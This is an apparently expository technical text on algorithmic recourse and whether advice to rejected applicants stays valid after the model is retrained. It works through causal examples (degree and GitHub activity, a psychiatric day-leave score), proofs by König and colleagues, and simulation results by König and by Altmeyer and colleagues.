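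Miller, Milli and Hardt, in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), separate gaming from improvement by asking what a person's outcome would have been if they had changed their features. They compare this counterfactual outcome to a standard quantity in causal inference, the "effect of treatment on the treated", which is the average effect among the people who actually receive a treatment. If the treatment is to change only an effect variable, this average is exactly zero when the background factors persist.

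A company can therefore calculate the damage before anyone acts. It knows h(x′) for every rejected profile and where its advice sends people, so it can compute g(x) from the old records alone. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) contains a matching result for classifiers that use only non-causal features. The original data are enough to construct the best such classifier for the population after people have adapted, if we know how they respond. The company can't do this for advice that changes causes, because the old scores don't show how much a degree will help people who never had one.

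Few recourse methods recommend changes to effect variables alone. A person might have to earn a degree and make more commits. Theorem D.1 of König and colleagues covers such mixtures, under an extra assumption about the equations that ensures people who changed only causes succeed at the rate h(x). The success rate at a profile is then a weighted average of three rates: h(x) for people who did not change effect variables, a rate no higher than t for those who changed only effect variables, and an unconstrained rate for those who changed both. The theorem guarantees that some accepted profile will have a different success rate from before, but not that the rate falls below t, because the third group's rate could be high.

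The mixture matters most to the people who did improve. Let b be the fraction of followers at x who changed only effect variables, let g₁ be their success rate, and let g₂ > t be the success rate of the other followers there. The advice is valid at x if b·g₁ + (1 − b)·g₂ ≥ t, which gives

b ≤ (g₂ − t)/(g₂ − g₁).

With g₁ = 0.3, g₂ = 0.65 and t = 0.5, the limit is 43%. If more than 43% of the followers with this profile reached it by using a commit tool, the retrained model also rejects those who spent years on a degree, provided the post-recourse share is high enough.

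In credit scoring, people sometimes change a predictive feature without changing the outcome. Kühne and colleagues describe "piggybacking", in which a company charges an applicant $1,000 to $2,000 to be named as an authorised user on a stranger's old, well-maintained credit card account. The applicant never receives the card, but the account's history appears in their credit record. Their ability to repay doesn't change. Brevoort and colleagues, cited by Kühne and colleagues, estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit category.

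In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. US rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, and credit records do not show which authorised users are spouses, so after legal warnings FICO gave the accounts less weight instead. Dropping them would not have changed overall accuracy by a statistically detectable amount, but would have made the score significantly less accurate for applicants with no more than two accounts of their own. Google went further with the keywords tag, a list of search terms that website owners could add to a page without visitors seeing it. After many owners filled the tag with irrelevant terms, Google removed it from its ranking algorithm.

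In both cases, a company decided to discount the feature. Neither involved automatic retraining, or recommendations from FICO or Google to the applicants or website owners. But they do show that many people will change such features when it is easy, and that honest users can lose out when a company responds. Avasarala and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

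### When background factors are resampled

If the background factors are drawn afresh before the second application, a follower's outcome can change even though the action did nothing to improve it. The new outcome is Yᵖ = f(D, U_Yᵖ), where U_Yᵖ is a new draw. The old profile then provides no information about Yᵖ beyond the value of the causes. The new value of the effect variable provides none either, because the follower chose it. What remains is the average success rate of everyone with the same causes. For followers who changed only effect variables, this gives

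g(x) = P(L = 1 | X_C = x_C),

where X_C stands for the causes. Proposition E.1 of König and colleagues combines this rate with h(x), which applies to everyone who left the effect variables alone. Followers whose causes are good enough by themselves stay accepted after retraining. If the rate given their causes is below t, a large enough post-recourse share leads to their rejection.

König and colleagues illustrate this with a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. The staff know the patient's general score, C, and the result of a quick examination of their mood that day, E. They describe Y as the risk of self-harm, but in their equations high values lead to acceptance, so it is easier to read Y as a safety score, where higher is better:

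Y := C + U_Y, E := Y + U_E, L = 1 if Y ≥ 0.

C, U_Y and U_E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. U_Y could be the weather and U_E the choice of exam questions, both of which change from day to day.

The score h(c, e) follows from combining two pieces of evidence. Given C = c alone, Y is normal with mean c and variance 1. The examination measures Y with an error that also has variance 1, so the two sources count equally, and given both of them Y has mean (c + e)/2 and variance 1/2. The probability that Y is at least 0 is therefore

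h(c, e) = Φ((c + e)/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At t = 0.5 the model accepts a patient if c + e ≥ 0. The cheapest change to the examination result takes a rejected patient exactly to the line e = −c.

A patient with c = −1 and e = 0 has a score of Φ(−0.71) = 0.24. The advice is to give different answers and raise the examination result to 1, where the score is 0.50. With resampled factors, the true probability is Φ(−1) = 0.16, which is lower than the original 0.24 although the patient has done nothing harmful. The probability falls because a result of 0 was better than expected for a general score of −1, so it was evidence of a good day, and the next day's draw is independent of that day's.

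A second patient has c = 1 and e = −2. The original score is again 0.24, and the advice is again to raise the examination result by 1. This patient's factors were unfavorable at first, so resampling them raises the true probability to Φ(1) = 0.84. If the factors persist, both patients stay at 0.24, because nothing that affects the outcome has changed.

The retrained model's decision depends on everyone who reaches the same profile, including people who started with lower or higher examination results than the patient. With persistent factors, the followers with general score c are the people for whom U_Y + U_E < −2c, and they have a good outcome if U_Y ≥ −c. Their success rate is therefore P(U_Y ≥ −c | U_Y + U_E < −2c), which gives the third row of the table.

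| | General score −1, examination result 0 → 1 | General score +1, examination result −2 → −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score before the change | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Original score after the change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Followers' success rate at the new profile, persistent factors | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Followers' success rate at the new profile, resampled factors | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Decision after retraining, persistent factors | reject | reject |
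| Decision after retraining, resampled factors | reject | accept |

In this example, any positive post-recourse share changes the decisions, because the profiles sit exactly at the original model's acceptance threshold. A practical model smooths over neighbouring profiles, so more people would have to follow the recommendations before its decisions changed.

If every rejected patient follows the advice, the original model predicts a 50% chance of a good outcome for each of them. With persistent factors, one in six has a good outcome, and the retrained model rejects all of them. With resampled factors, 30% have a good outcome. In that case, the retrained model's decision on the line depends only on whether the general score c is at least 0. About 80% of the followers have a negative c and are rejected, while the other 20% stay accepted.

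The advice did little for those 20%. If the second patient had come back the next day and answered the questions honestly, the original model would have accepted them with a probability of 92%, because someone with a general score of 1 rarely gets an examination result below −1. For the first patient, the probability is 8%. Changing the examination result therefore helps people like the first patient only until the model is retrained, and most of the people it still works for afterwards needed only a second try.

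Real background factors usually persist in part and are resampled in part. In the exam example of Plečko and colleagues, the combined effect of ability, stress and sleep at the first attempt has a correlation of 2/3 with their combined effect at the second, given the weights chosen for the three factors. If U_Y in the psychiatric example had the same correlation between the two days, the second patient's chance of a good outcome would be exactly 50%. About 55% of all the people who reach that patient's new profile by following the advice would succeed, so the retrained model would still accept them. The rate for the first patient's new profile would be 13%. The advice can therefore keep working for people with good causes even if much of their bad luck persists, but it fails for people with poor causes at every degree of persistence.

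## Proofs and counterexample: when advice to change only causes holds, and when it fails

Restricting advice to causes removes one of the two arrows that can make recourse fail after retraining. The other arrow, from effect variables to the action, remains if the decision model uses an effect variable, such as a person's old GitHub profile, because that variable then helps determine whether the person gets any advice. König and colleagues give an example in which this arrow alone makes the advice fail. They also prove that the advice still works despite this arrow if either of two conditions on the background factors holds.

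### A degree that helps and still fails

In the example, half of all applicants have a degree (D = 1) and half do not (D = 0). Each has an unobserved level of autonomy, U_L, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both groups and stays the same when people reapply. Qualification L and GitHub activity G follow from these equations:

L := 1 if U_L > 0.55, for people without a degree

L := 1 if U_L > 0.45, for people with a degree

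G := L for people without a degree, and G := 1 for people with one

The degree lowers the autonomy a person needs from 0.55 to 0.45. People without a degree have a busy GitHub profile only if they are qualified, while everyone with a degree has one, as if the course required it. At t = 0.5, the original model treats the four possible profiles as follows.

| Degree | GitHub profile | Share of applicants | Autonomy | Score | Decision |
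|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | quiet | 27.5% | 0 to 0.55 | 0 | reject |
| no | busy | 22.5% | above 0.55 | 1 | accept |
| yes | quiet | 0% | | | |
| yes | busy | 50% | 0 to 1 | 0.55 | accept |

The model therefore rejects only people with no degree and a quiet profile, and the rejection shows that their autonomy is at most 0.55. Suppose they all follow advice to earn a degree. Their GitHub profiles become busy, so they now look exactly like the earlier degree holders. But only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 have become qualified, which gives a success rate of

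g = 0.10/0.55 = 0.18,

compared with 0.55 for the earlier degree holders.

The degree lowers the required autonomy by the same amount for both groups, but 45% of the earlier degree holders had enough autonomy to qualify without it, and none of the followers did. If the degree lowered the requirement to 0.30, 70% of earlier degree holders would be qualified, but only 0.25/0.55 = 45% of followers. The advice is valid only if the degree qualifies at least half of the people whom the model turned down.

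To find the retrained probability, take 1,000 retraining records with a post-recourse share of 20%. Of the 800 original applicants, 400 have a degree and 220 of those are qualified. All 200 followers have a degree, and about 36 of them are qualified. The retrained probability is 256/600 = 0.43, so the model now rejects everyone with a degree. The critical share is

s* = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.318) = 0.073,

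so the decision flips once followers make up just over 7% of the data. From then on the model accepts only self-taught applicants, and it also rejects the earlier degree holders, although most of them are qualified.

The appendix to the preprint by König and colleagues gives 0.4844 for the probability at a 20% share, but the formula beside it, 0.2 × 0.1/0.55 + 0.8 × 0.55, equals 0.476. The formula also treats followers as 20% of the people with this profile, when they are a third. The probability is below 0.5 in each case, so the conclusion stands.

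In this example, advice to fake GitHub activity would keep working with more followers than advice to get a degree, because faking takes people far beyond the threshold, while the degree takes them to a score of only 0.55. Those who fake activity would have the same profile as the self-taught applicants, whose original score is 1, but none of the fakers would be qualified. With 22.5% of the original applicants at that profile, the critical share is 0.225 × 0.5/(0.225 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 18%. The degree, unlike faking, makes some followers better candidates.

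König and colleagues conclude that the only remedy in such a setting is a decision model that ignores effect variables, and they warn that this may greatly reduce accuracy. In the example, a model that uses only the degree accepts everyone who has one and rejects everyone else. Its advice is valid because the people it rejects have the full range of autonomy and 55% of them are qualified after earning a degree. But its accuracy is 55%, compared with 77.5% for the original model, and it rejects all the self-taught applicants, who are all qualified.

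### When the background factors are drawn afresh

If the background factors of the outcome and of the effect variables are drawn again, independently of their old values, the old GitHub profile gives no information about their values at the second application, so it does no harm. König and colleagues call this condition Assumption 5.4 and state in Proposition 5.5 that, under it, any method that avoids changing effect variables is performatively valid.

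In the causal graph, drawing U_Y afresh removes the link between its old and new values, which closes the path from the old GitHub profile to the new outcome. The result also follows without the graph. A follower whose causes now have the values x_C gets a new U_Y from the same distribution as everyone else. The follower's new outcome and effect variables therefore come from the same equations as those of any earlier applicant with those causes, so followers and earlier applicants with the same full profile have the same success rate, g(x) = h(x). This holds even if the background factors of the causes persist, because the model takes the causes as inputs.

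If autonomy were drawn again in the degree example, 55% of followers would be qualified and the advice would hold at every share. However, 45% of the rejected applicants would also become qualified by waiting and reapplying, and the original model would accept them. A fresh draw is plausible for the weather or the choice of exam questions, but hardly for someone's capacity to work alone.

### When the background factors stay the same

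With persistent background factors, causes-only advice can still be valid if the new profile reveals as much about them as the old one did. Assumption 5.6 makes this precise. Write C for the causes, E for the effect variable and S for any other direct causes of E. The condition is that E can be written as

E = f_agg(C, S, b(U_Y, U_E)),

and that this equation can be solved for b. In other words, the two background factors influence E only through one combined quantity b, and anyone who knows the profile can calculate b from it.

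Linear models with additive background factors meet the condition. If Y = l(C) + U_Y and E = βY + γS + U_E, where l is a linear function, then substituting the first equation into the second gives

E = βl(C) + γS + (βU_Y + U_E).

The combined quantity is b = βU_Y + U_E, which we recover by subtracting the known terms from E. In multiplicative models, we divide instead. If Y = m(C)·U_Y and E = k·Y·S·U_E, then E = k·m(C)·S·(U_Y·U_E), so we can recover b = U_Y·U_E as long as k·m(C)·S is not zero. This can fail when E is not a pure product of its inputs. For example, if E = (1 + Y)·U_E, the background factors enter as U_E + m(C)·U_Y·U_E, and no single quantity b captures them for every value of C.

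Theorem 5.7 of König and colleagues states that if this condition holds and U_Y and U_E keep their values, any method that leaves effect variables alone is performatively valid. The proof compares what the old and new profiles reveal:

1. The old profile depends on U_Y and U_E only through b. The advice is calculated from that profile, so it can contain information about b, but not about how b divides into U_Y and U_E.
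2. The action changes causes and leaves the background factors as they were. The same equation then produces the new value of E, so the new profile reveals the same b.
3. All earlier applicants with the profile x had the same b as the followers who arrive there. Once b is known, U_Y has the same distribution in both groups, and so the outcome f(x_C, U_Y) has the same success rate, h(x).

In the formal version, the probability that the advice brings someone to x appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. This probability cancels because it depends on the background factors only through b, which x determines.

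In the psychiatric example, where Y = C + U_Y and E = Y + U_E, a patient with a general score of C = −1 and an examination result of E = 0 has b = E − C = 1. Suppose treatment raises C to −0.5. With the same background factors, E rises to 0.5 and b is still 1. The patient's model score is now 0.50, exactly at the threshold, with no margin. Earlier patients with this profile also had b = 1, and half of them had a good outcome, as half of the followers do. Retraining therefore doesn't change the score, and the advice holds whatever the share of followers in the retraining data.

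The degree example violates the condition because a degree makes everyone's GitHub profile busy, so the profile no longer shows whether autonomy is above 0.55. Features that are capped, banded or recorded as yes or no generally cause the same problem, because many values of b produce the same record. Such features are common in hiring and lending.

Advice can remain valid despite a violation. Suppose the staff record only whether the examination result is at least 0, a pass, or below 0, a fail. A patient with a general score of −0.5 who fails must have b < 0.5. If treatment raises the general score to 0.5, the patient passes the next examination if b ≥ −0.5. Followers from this starting point who pass therefore have b between −0.5 and 0.5, while the earlier patients who passed with a general score of 0.5 include people with much higher values of b. The success rate is 76% for these followers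 and 86% for the earlier patients. Retraining lowers the predicted probability of success, but not below 50%.

### What the guarantee for ICR covers

ICR recommends changes to causes only, so both results apply to it. Corollary 5.9 of König and colleagues combines them and states that "without additional assumptions" performative validity can be guaranteed only for ICR and not for CR or CE. The corollary applies only where Assumption 5.4 or 5.6 holds, and its proof uses Proposition 5.5 and Theorem 5.7. The guarantee therefore requires background factors that are either all drawn afresh or all unchanged, and in the second case b must also be invertible. As before, it also requires that there are no unobserved confounders. Because of these limits, the corollary does not contradict the degree example, in which ICR fails.

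The degree example proves that some causes-only advice fails, but it does not specify a recourse method. Whether ICR would give that advice depends on the version. Individualised ICR infers from the quiet GitHub profile that autonomy is at most 0.55, and calculates that a degree would lead to a good outcome with a probability of 0.18. With a success target r of 0.5 or more, it does not recommend the degree. Nothing else would make these applicants qualified, so they get no recommendation, but they avoid years of study that would probably not help them.

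Subpopulation ICR ignores the GitHub profile, which a degree would change, and averages over everyone without a degree. This includes the self-taught applicants, who are already qualified and don't need advice. The average is

0.55 × 0.18 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.55,

so with a target between 0.5 and 0.55 the method recommends the degree to people whose real chance is 0.18. A target above 0.55 would prevent this. But in general a company that uses the subpopulation version can't tell how high a target it needs, because that depends on how much the rejected applicants differ from the average.

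For individualised ICR, we can say when a target of at least t is enough by itself. Suppose that the old profile x′ and the action a together determine the new profile x. Learning that a follower has arrived at x then adds nothing to what the method already knew, so their probability of success is still P(Lᵖ = 1 | x′, do(a)), which is at least r. The success rate g(x) is an average of these probabilities over everyone who arrives at x, and so

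g(x) ≥ r ≥ t.

The advice is valid for equations of any form, as long as the method's causal model is correct. This holds even when some followers started from much worse profiles than others, because each follower had to meet the target separately.

The argument fails if followers from one old profile can end up at several new ones, because ICR's target then applies to their average across those profiles. Suppose half of the followers from a profile arrive at A, where 80% of them succeed, and half at B, where 40% do. Their average success rate is 60%, so the advice meets a target of 0.6. But if the original model accepts B and no followers with better chances arrive there, the retrained model rejects B when the post-recourse share is high enough. The new profile is uncertain if the relevant background factors cannot all be inferred from the old one, as with the pass or fail examination,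 or if some of those factors are drawn again.

### When background factors partly persist

The two guarantees cover complete resampling and complete persistence, but most real cases lie between them. Plečko and colleagues model these cases by dividing each background factor into a fixed part and a variable part. In the simplest case, the variable part is redrawn from the same distribution as before, which they call post-recourse stability. Under this condition, the relation between a variable and its direct causes would be the same after recourse as before if everyone took part, so a company can use its old data to predict the new data.

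The condition excludes cases in which people generally do better or worse at a second attempt. In the exam example, attending office hours adds one point to the score, and a student needs one point to pass. A student who scored 0 without attending has a 50% chance of passing after following the advice, if stress and sleep are as variable as before. Plečko and colleagues also consider students who, before the retake, are on average one unit more stressed and sleep one unit less. The student's average score then drops by two points and their chance of passing is only 14%, a change that could not be predicted from the old data.

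Even with post-recourse stability, neither of the guarantees from König and colleagues applies to partial persistence. We can see what happens in the psychiatric model, with U_Y and U_E normally distributed as before. Let ρ_Y be the correlation between the old and new values of U_Y, and ρ_E the same for U_E. The new profile reveals bᵖ = U_Yᵖ + U_Eᵖ. The best estimate of U_Yᵖ from this is bᵖ/2, and the error of the estimate is (U_Yᵖ − U_Eᵖ)/2. The old profile helps to predict the outcome only if this error is correlated with the old b = U_Y + U_E. The covariance between them is

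(ρ_Y − ρ_E)/2.

Causes-only advice is therefore valid in this model whenever the two background factors persist to the same degree. Proposition 5.5 covers the case ρ_Y = ρ_E = 0 and Theorem 5.7 the case ρ_Y = ρ_E = 1, but the advice is also valid for every equal pair of values in between. If ρ_Y is larger than ρ_E, a bad old profile still predicts a worse outcome for the person, even once the new profile is known. ρ_Y is probably larger in most cases, because ability lasts longer than luck in a test.

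Suppose that U_Y is a lasting trait of the patient instead of the weather, and that only the choice of examination questions changes (ρ_Y = 1, ρ_E = 0). A patient with C = 0 and E = −2 has b = −2, so U_Y is normal with mean −1. Individualised ICR with a target of 0.5 recommends raising the general score to 1, which brings the average safety score to 0. In fact, everyone for whom it recommends a general score of 1 has b = −2. Given a new examination result e, their safety score has mean e/3 and variance 1/3, and so their success rate is

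g(1, e) = Φ(e/√3).

When the general score is 1, the original model accepts any examination result of −1 or more. But followers reach a success rate of 50% only if their new result is at least 0. With a result of −0.5, for example, the original model's score is 0.64, but the followers' success rate is 39%. The original model accepts about 79% of the followers, while a model retrained on followers alone accepts only 50%. So individualised ICR can be performatively invalid in a linear additive model, with a correct causal model and a target equal to t, if ability persists and measurement error does not.

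A higher target helps. At r = 0.95, ICR would recommend raising this patient's general score to 2.16 instead of 1, so the treatment would have to achieve more than twice as much. Followers who reach that score have a success rate above 50% at every examination result that the original model accepts. The problem remains only for the 5% of the population with the lowest values of b, and they lose their acceptance only in a narrow range of results unless b is extremely low.

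Plečko and colleagues describe how strongly the two occasions are linked by comparing a person's rank among people with the same causes before and after recourse, which avoids assuming normal distributions. They model the joint distribution of the two ranks with Frank's copula, a standard formula whose single parameter they express as Kendall's τ. For two people picked at random, τ is the probability that their order is the same on both occasions minus the probability that it is reversed. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at τ = 0 the new rank is independent of the old one.

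If τ = 2/3 for autonomy in the degree example, two people keep their order five times out of six, and 24% of the followers would be qualified. The advice to earn a degree is valid only if τ is no more than about 0.10, so that two people keep their order at most 55% of the time. Resampling therefore has to be almost complete for the advice to be valid here, since even a weak link leaves too many followers below the threshold.

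No amount of data on people who applied only once is enough to determine τ. Plečko and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the calculation for a range of values. They do this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit, for an action that cuts the applicants' credit use to 20% of their limit and raises the share of their accounts never overdue to 85%. As τ falls from 1 to 0.7, the predicted scores after the action spread out, and the probability of crossing the decision boundary generally changes.

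τ could be measured with paired data, which record the same person before and after recourse. The method ranks each follower on both occasions, finds the value of τ that best fits the pairs, and tests whether Frank's copula describes them adequately. Plečko and colleagues tried the test on simulated credit data, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs in each of 100 runs. When the copula was correct, the test produced no more false alarms than it should. It usually detected the violation of post-recourse stability when everyone's rank improved at the second attempt.

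If the test fails, a company with enough pairs can drop the copula and predict each new value directly from the old value and the old and new causes. Plečko and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normally distributed background factors, including the old record reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to about (1 − ρ²)σ² in large samples, where ρ is the correlation between the background factors on the two occasions. For the exam, where ρ is 2/3, the reduction is 44%. In their simulation with improving ranks, the direct method also came closer to the true distribution than a method that ignored the first attempt, and the method that wrongly assumed the copula did worst.

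Plečko and colleagues study success with a fixed classifier, and performative validity requires slightly different information. In the psychiatric model, a company can estimate the correlation between b and bᵖ, which is (ρ_Y + ρ_E)/2, from paired profiles. If the correlation is 0.5, both background factors may half persist, in which case the advice is valid, or the trait may persist completely and the examination error not at all, in which case the advice can fail. The paired profiles look identical in the two cases. To tell them apart, the company also needs the followers' outcomes, so that it can check whether the old profile still helps to predict them once the new one is known. If it doesn't, the action can't help to predict them either, because it depends only on the old profile, and the condition for an unchanged score holds.

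Such a check needs a representative group of followers. Pairs exist only for people whom the original model rejected, and the method of Plečko and colleagues accounts for this. It can also correct for differences in who follows the advice, if those differences depend only on recorded features and people with every rejected profile have some chance of following it. It cannot correct for unrecorded motivation. The guarantees of König and colleagues have a similar limit, because they assume that all rejected applicants act on the advice. In the degree example, if the people whom a degree would qualify were twice as likely as the others to finish it, the followers' success rate would be 31% instead of 18%. For the advice to be valid, those people would have to be four and a half times as likely as the others to finish.

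## Simulations: how often followers are rejected after retraining

The proofs establish which kinds of advice can fail after retraining. To measure how many followers would lose their acceptance, König and colleagues simulated six populations. Each has one cause C, an outcome Y and one effect variable E, and an applicant is qualified if Y is at least the population's median. Five use invented equations, which differ in whether the relations are linear and whether the background factors are added, multiplied or cubed. The sixth concerns college admission, where the model predicts first-year grades. König and colleagues drew its applicants from linear equations that they fitted to a public dataset of SAT scores and grades, using a causal graph from earlier research.

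For each population, König and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 applicants, using a decision tree for the invented equations and a logistic regression for the grades. They then calculated advice for 5,000 rejected applicants (1,000 for the grades) and worked out what would happen to each person who followed it. They kept the background factors the same, so the equations gave every follower's true outcome. Half of the followers went into the retraining data, together with their old records and an equal number of accepted applicants, so post-recourse records made up one third of that data. The other half served as the test group. The researchers counted how many people in this group the original and retrained models each accepted, and repeated the procedure 10 times.

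### Changes in the acceptance rate

The table gives the average change in the followers' acceptance rate after retraining, in percentage points.

| Population | CE | Individualised CR | Subpopulation CR | ICR (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive factors | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative factors | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive factors | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
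| Nonlinear, multiplicative factors | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

The original model accepts every profile that a counterfactual explanation recommends, so a loss of 81 points means that only about 19% of those followers are still accepted after retraining. The theory predicts an even larger loss, because the equations for the grades have the same form as those in the psychiatric example, where an optimal predictor rejects every follower who changed only the effect variable. A logistic regression can only shift or tilt a single straight boundary, which is probably why it still accepts some of them.

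The results vary little between runs, except in the linear multiplicative population, where the standard deviation is 18 points. In that population, exactly half the applicants have an outcome of 4 or less, and the next possible value is 5. The median of a random sample can therefore fall on either side of this gap, so the definition of "qualified" may have changed from run to run.

### The population in which CE and CR kept working

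König and colleagues conclude that CE and CR "cause severe performative invalidity", but this is not true of the nonlinear multiplicative population. CE and subpopulation CR lost only about 1 point there, and individualised CR lost 16. The paper does not discuss the exception, but its equations suggest an explanation:

Y = C² · U_Y

E = (Y + C)² · U_E

Each background factor is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If we read the paper's formula for the cause as a mixture of two distributions, C is a whole number from 1 to 6 and the median of Y is 16. Applicants with C = 1 or C = 2, who make up 87% of those rejected, can never be qualified because their Y is at most 12. A model that has learned this rejects them whatever the value of their effect variable E, so faking E does not help them.

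CE and CR have to raise the cause to get these people accepted, even though changing the effect variable takes less effort. The lowest sufficient value is C = 3, where Y is 9, 18 or 27, so 75% of these people become qualified. The other 13% of rejected applicants already have C = 3 but an unfavorable U_Y. They can be accepted by changing E alone, which leaves them unqualified. Altogether, about 65% of the followers are qualified, enough for the retrained model to keep accepting them at t = 0.5.

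Individualised CR does worse because it has more information. It can infer from an applicant's old profile whether C = 3 will make them qualified. If so, E rises by itself and the method recommends nothing more. If not, the method also recommends a change to E, so the original model accepts the applicant even though they are still unqualified. Only the unqualified followers then have an artificial value of E, so the retrained model can probably identify many of them. Under CE, everyone in the group gets much the same target profile, so the retrained model accepts those who did not improve along with the majority who did.

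In the other populations, CE and CR could get applicants accepted by changing the effect variable, and they did so. The contrast suggests that their failure after retraining depends on whether applicants can be accepted without changing a cause. A company could check this for its own model before giving advice, by counting the rejected applicants who would be accepted if only their effect variables changed.

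### Why some followers of ICR did better than predicted

Individualised ICR left the acceptance rate unchanged in the cubic population, but it did change the success rates behind the decisions. Followers were more likely to be qualified than earlier applicants with the same profile, by 21 percentage points on average and by 67 at most. The equations are

Y = (C + U_Y)³

E = (C + U_E − Y)³,

where U_Y is 0, 1 or 2 and U_E is 0 or 1. The median of Y is 0, so people are qualified if C + U_Y is at least 0.

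Applicants with C = −2 and E = 0 must have U_Y = 1, so individualised ICR can calculate that raising C to −1 is just enough to qualify them. All followers who reach C = −1 with E = 0 are therefore qualified. Only two thirds of the earlier applicants with that profile were, because they included people with U_Y = 0 as well as people with U_Y = 1. Followers with U_Y = 0 don't end up there because they are told to raise C to 0. Selection works in the followers' favour here, unlike in the degree example, because the method directs people to a profile only if they will be qualified once they have it.

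The gain of 67 points occurs at C = −2 and E = −1, where a third of the earlier applicants and all the followers are qualified. The original model rejects applicants with this profile. The retrained model does too, because only about 2% of the followers end up there, too few to raise its predicted probability above 0.38. Performative validity does not cover such cases, in which followers are qualified but still rejected.

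Subpopulation ICR produced no such gains. It ignores E, so with a high enough success target it sends everyone to C = 0, where all the earlier applicants were also qualified.

### What the experiments can establish

König and colleagues set the cost of changing the effect variable below the cost of changing the cause to bring out the differences between the methods. The losses in the table therefore indicate what happens when a method recommends changes to effect variables, but they do not estimate how often CE or CR would fail in practice. Whether a method recommends such changes in practice depends on how hard each change is for real applicants. Some effect variables, such as a supervised test result, are much harder to change than a GitHub profile.

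The result for ICR is stronger than the zeros in the table suggest. König and colleagues also compared success rates profile by profile in the five invented populations, and followers of ICR never did noticeably worse than earlier applicants with the same profile. Their advice therefore holds at every share, not only at one third. The theorem on invertible background factors already guarantees this result in the first two invented populations and in the grades population, which has linear equations, additive factors and full persistence, so the new evidence comes from the other three invented populations.

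Those three populations were not a hard test, however, because their background factors have only a few possible values, so a moderate change in the cause can make a good outcome certain. In the nonlinear multiplicative population, for example, everyone with C of at least 4 is qualified, whatever their background factors. Followers who reach such a value therefore cannot do worse than earlier applicants with the same value. None of the six populations resembles the degree example, in which earning a degree makes everyone's GitHub profile look the same.

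All the experiments also kept the background factors fixed, so they did not test the combination of lasting ability and changing measurement error that made individualised ICR fail in the psychiatric model.

The recommender also had information that a company would lack. Individualised CR and ICR used the true equations, and the subpopulation versions used the true conditional distributions instead of estimates from data. With the wrong causal graph, ICR might mistake an effect variable for a cause and recommend changing it, which would put its followers in the same position as CR's. Everyone also followed the advice, so the experiments leave out differences in who follows it and how thoroughly.

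### An earlier simulation of many rounds

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, had already simulated a company giving advice and retraining its model over 50 rounds. In each round, 5% of the people with a bad outcome received a recommendation and followed it, and the model was then trained further on the updated data. Nobody new entered the population. If the 5% always comes from those who have not yet followed a recommendation, about 92% of the original group have done so by the end.

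The simulations covered five ways of generating counterfactual explanations. The simplest, called Wachter after its first author, searches for the nearest accepted profile. DiCE produces several different suggestions, and Greedy searches for profiles that the model classifies with high confidence. REVISE and CLUE use a second model that has learned what realistic profiles look like. The data consisted of four artificial datasets with 1,000 people each and balanced samples of 5,000 records from three real ones, two about credit and one about Californian house prices. The classifiers were a logistic regression, a small neural network and a group of five such networks.

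Almost every combination changed the model considerably. On artificial data with overlapping classes, the final classifier classified up to nearly 25% of individuals differently from the original. The F-score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by 5 to 10 percentage points on untouched test data even for REVISE and CLUE, which did best there. On real data, the largest average drop was more than 10 points, for a credit card default dataset. Logistic regression was generally affected most. When a clear gap separated the two classes, the model still changed but lost almost no accuracy, presumably because its boundary could move within the gap without reclassifying many people.

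The simulation could have shown followers losing their acceptance only by accident, so these numbers are poor evidence that they do. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they treated everyone who followed valid advice as now truly belonging to the favourable class. A person who was going to default and moved to an accepted profile entered the training data as someone who would repay, whether or not the change affected repayment.

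This sets the followers' success rate g(x) to 1 at every profile, so adding followers can only raise the retrained probability. For an optimal predictor, all advice would then be performatively valid, including advice to buy automated commits.

The way the simulation stores records pushes the model in the same direction. A follower's new record replaces the old one, whereas König and colleagues keep both. For example, the model might reject a profile because only 20 of the 100 people who have it have a good outcome. After 50 rounds, about 74 of the other 80 have moved to other profiles, so their bad outcomes no longer count toward this one. That leaves 20 good outcomes among 26 records, so an optimal model now accepts the profile, although nobody who still has it has changed.

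The model therefore becomes more lenient, and its decision boundary moves towards the people it used to reject. Altmeyer and colleagues describe this as a cost to the decision-maker. In their example, a bank lends to more people, and more of them default. A university that notices a similar decline among its students stops offering recourse, which hurts later applicants. But if the bank recorded those defaults and retrained on them, its model would become stricter at the profiles that followers had moved to, which is the failure that König and colleagues found. The model changes in opposite directions in the two simulations mainly because Altmeyer and colleagues assume that followers improved, while König and colleagues calculate whether they did.

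To limit the shifts, Altmeyer and colleagues suggest adding the cost to other people to the problem that the recourse method solves:

minimise prediction loss + λ₁ · (cost to the person) + λ₂ · (cost to others).

They tried two versions of the last term. One, ClaPROAR, is the classifier's loss at the new profile, and the other is the distance from the new profile to the average member of the favourable class. They also tried requiring a higher score before a recommendation counts as successful. Dobiczek (2025), in *Applying Counterfactual Explanations in Evolving Scenarios and Expert Domains*, gives this threshold as 0.9. On the overlapping artificial data, all three strategies reduced the shifts at least as well as REVISE and CLUE, and combining them with those methods helped further. The benefits were less clear on the real datasets, where a smaller proportion of people had moved.

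All three strategies send people further into the accepted region. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a university applicant would then have to make changes large enough to raise their chance of graduating. This is true if the changes affect the outcome, but none of the strategies includes a test for that. If the changes have no effect, the extra margin only delays the applicant's rejection by a retrained model. Altmeyer and colleagues mention gaming as a limitation and recommend that later studies include causal methods.

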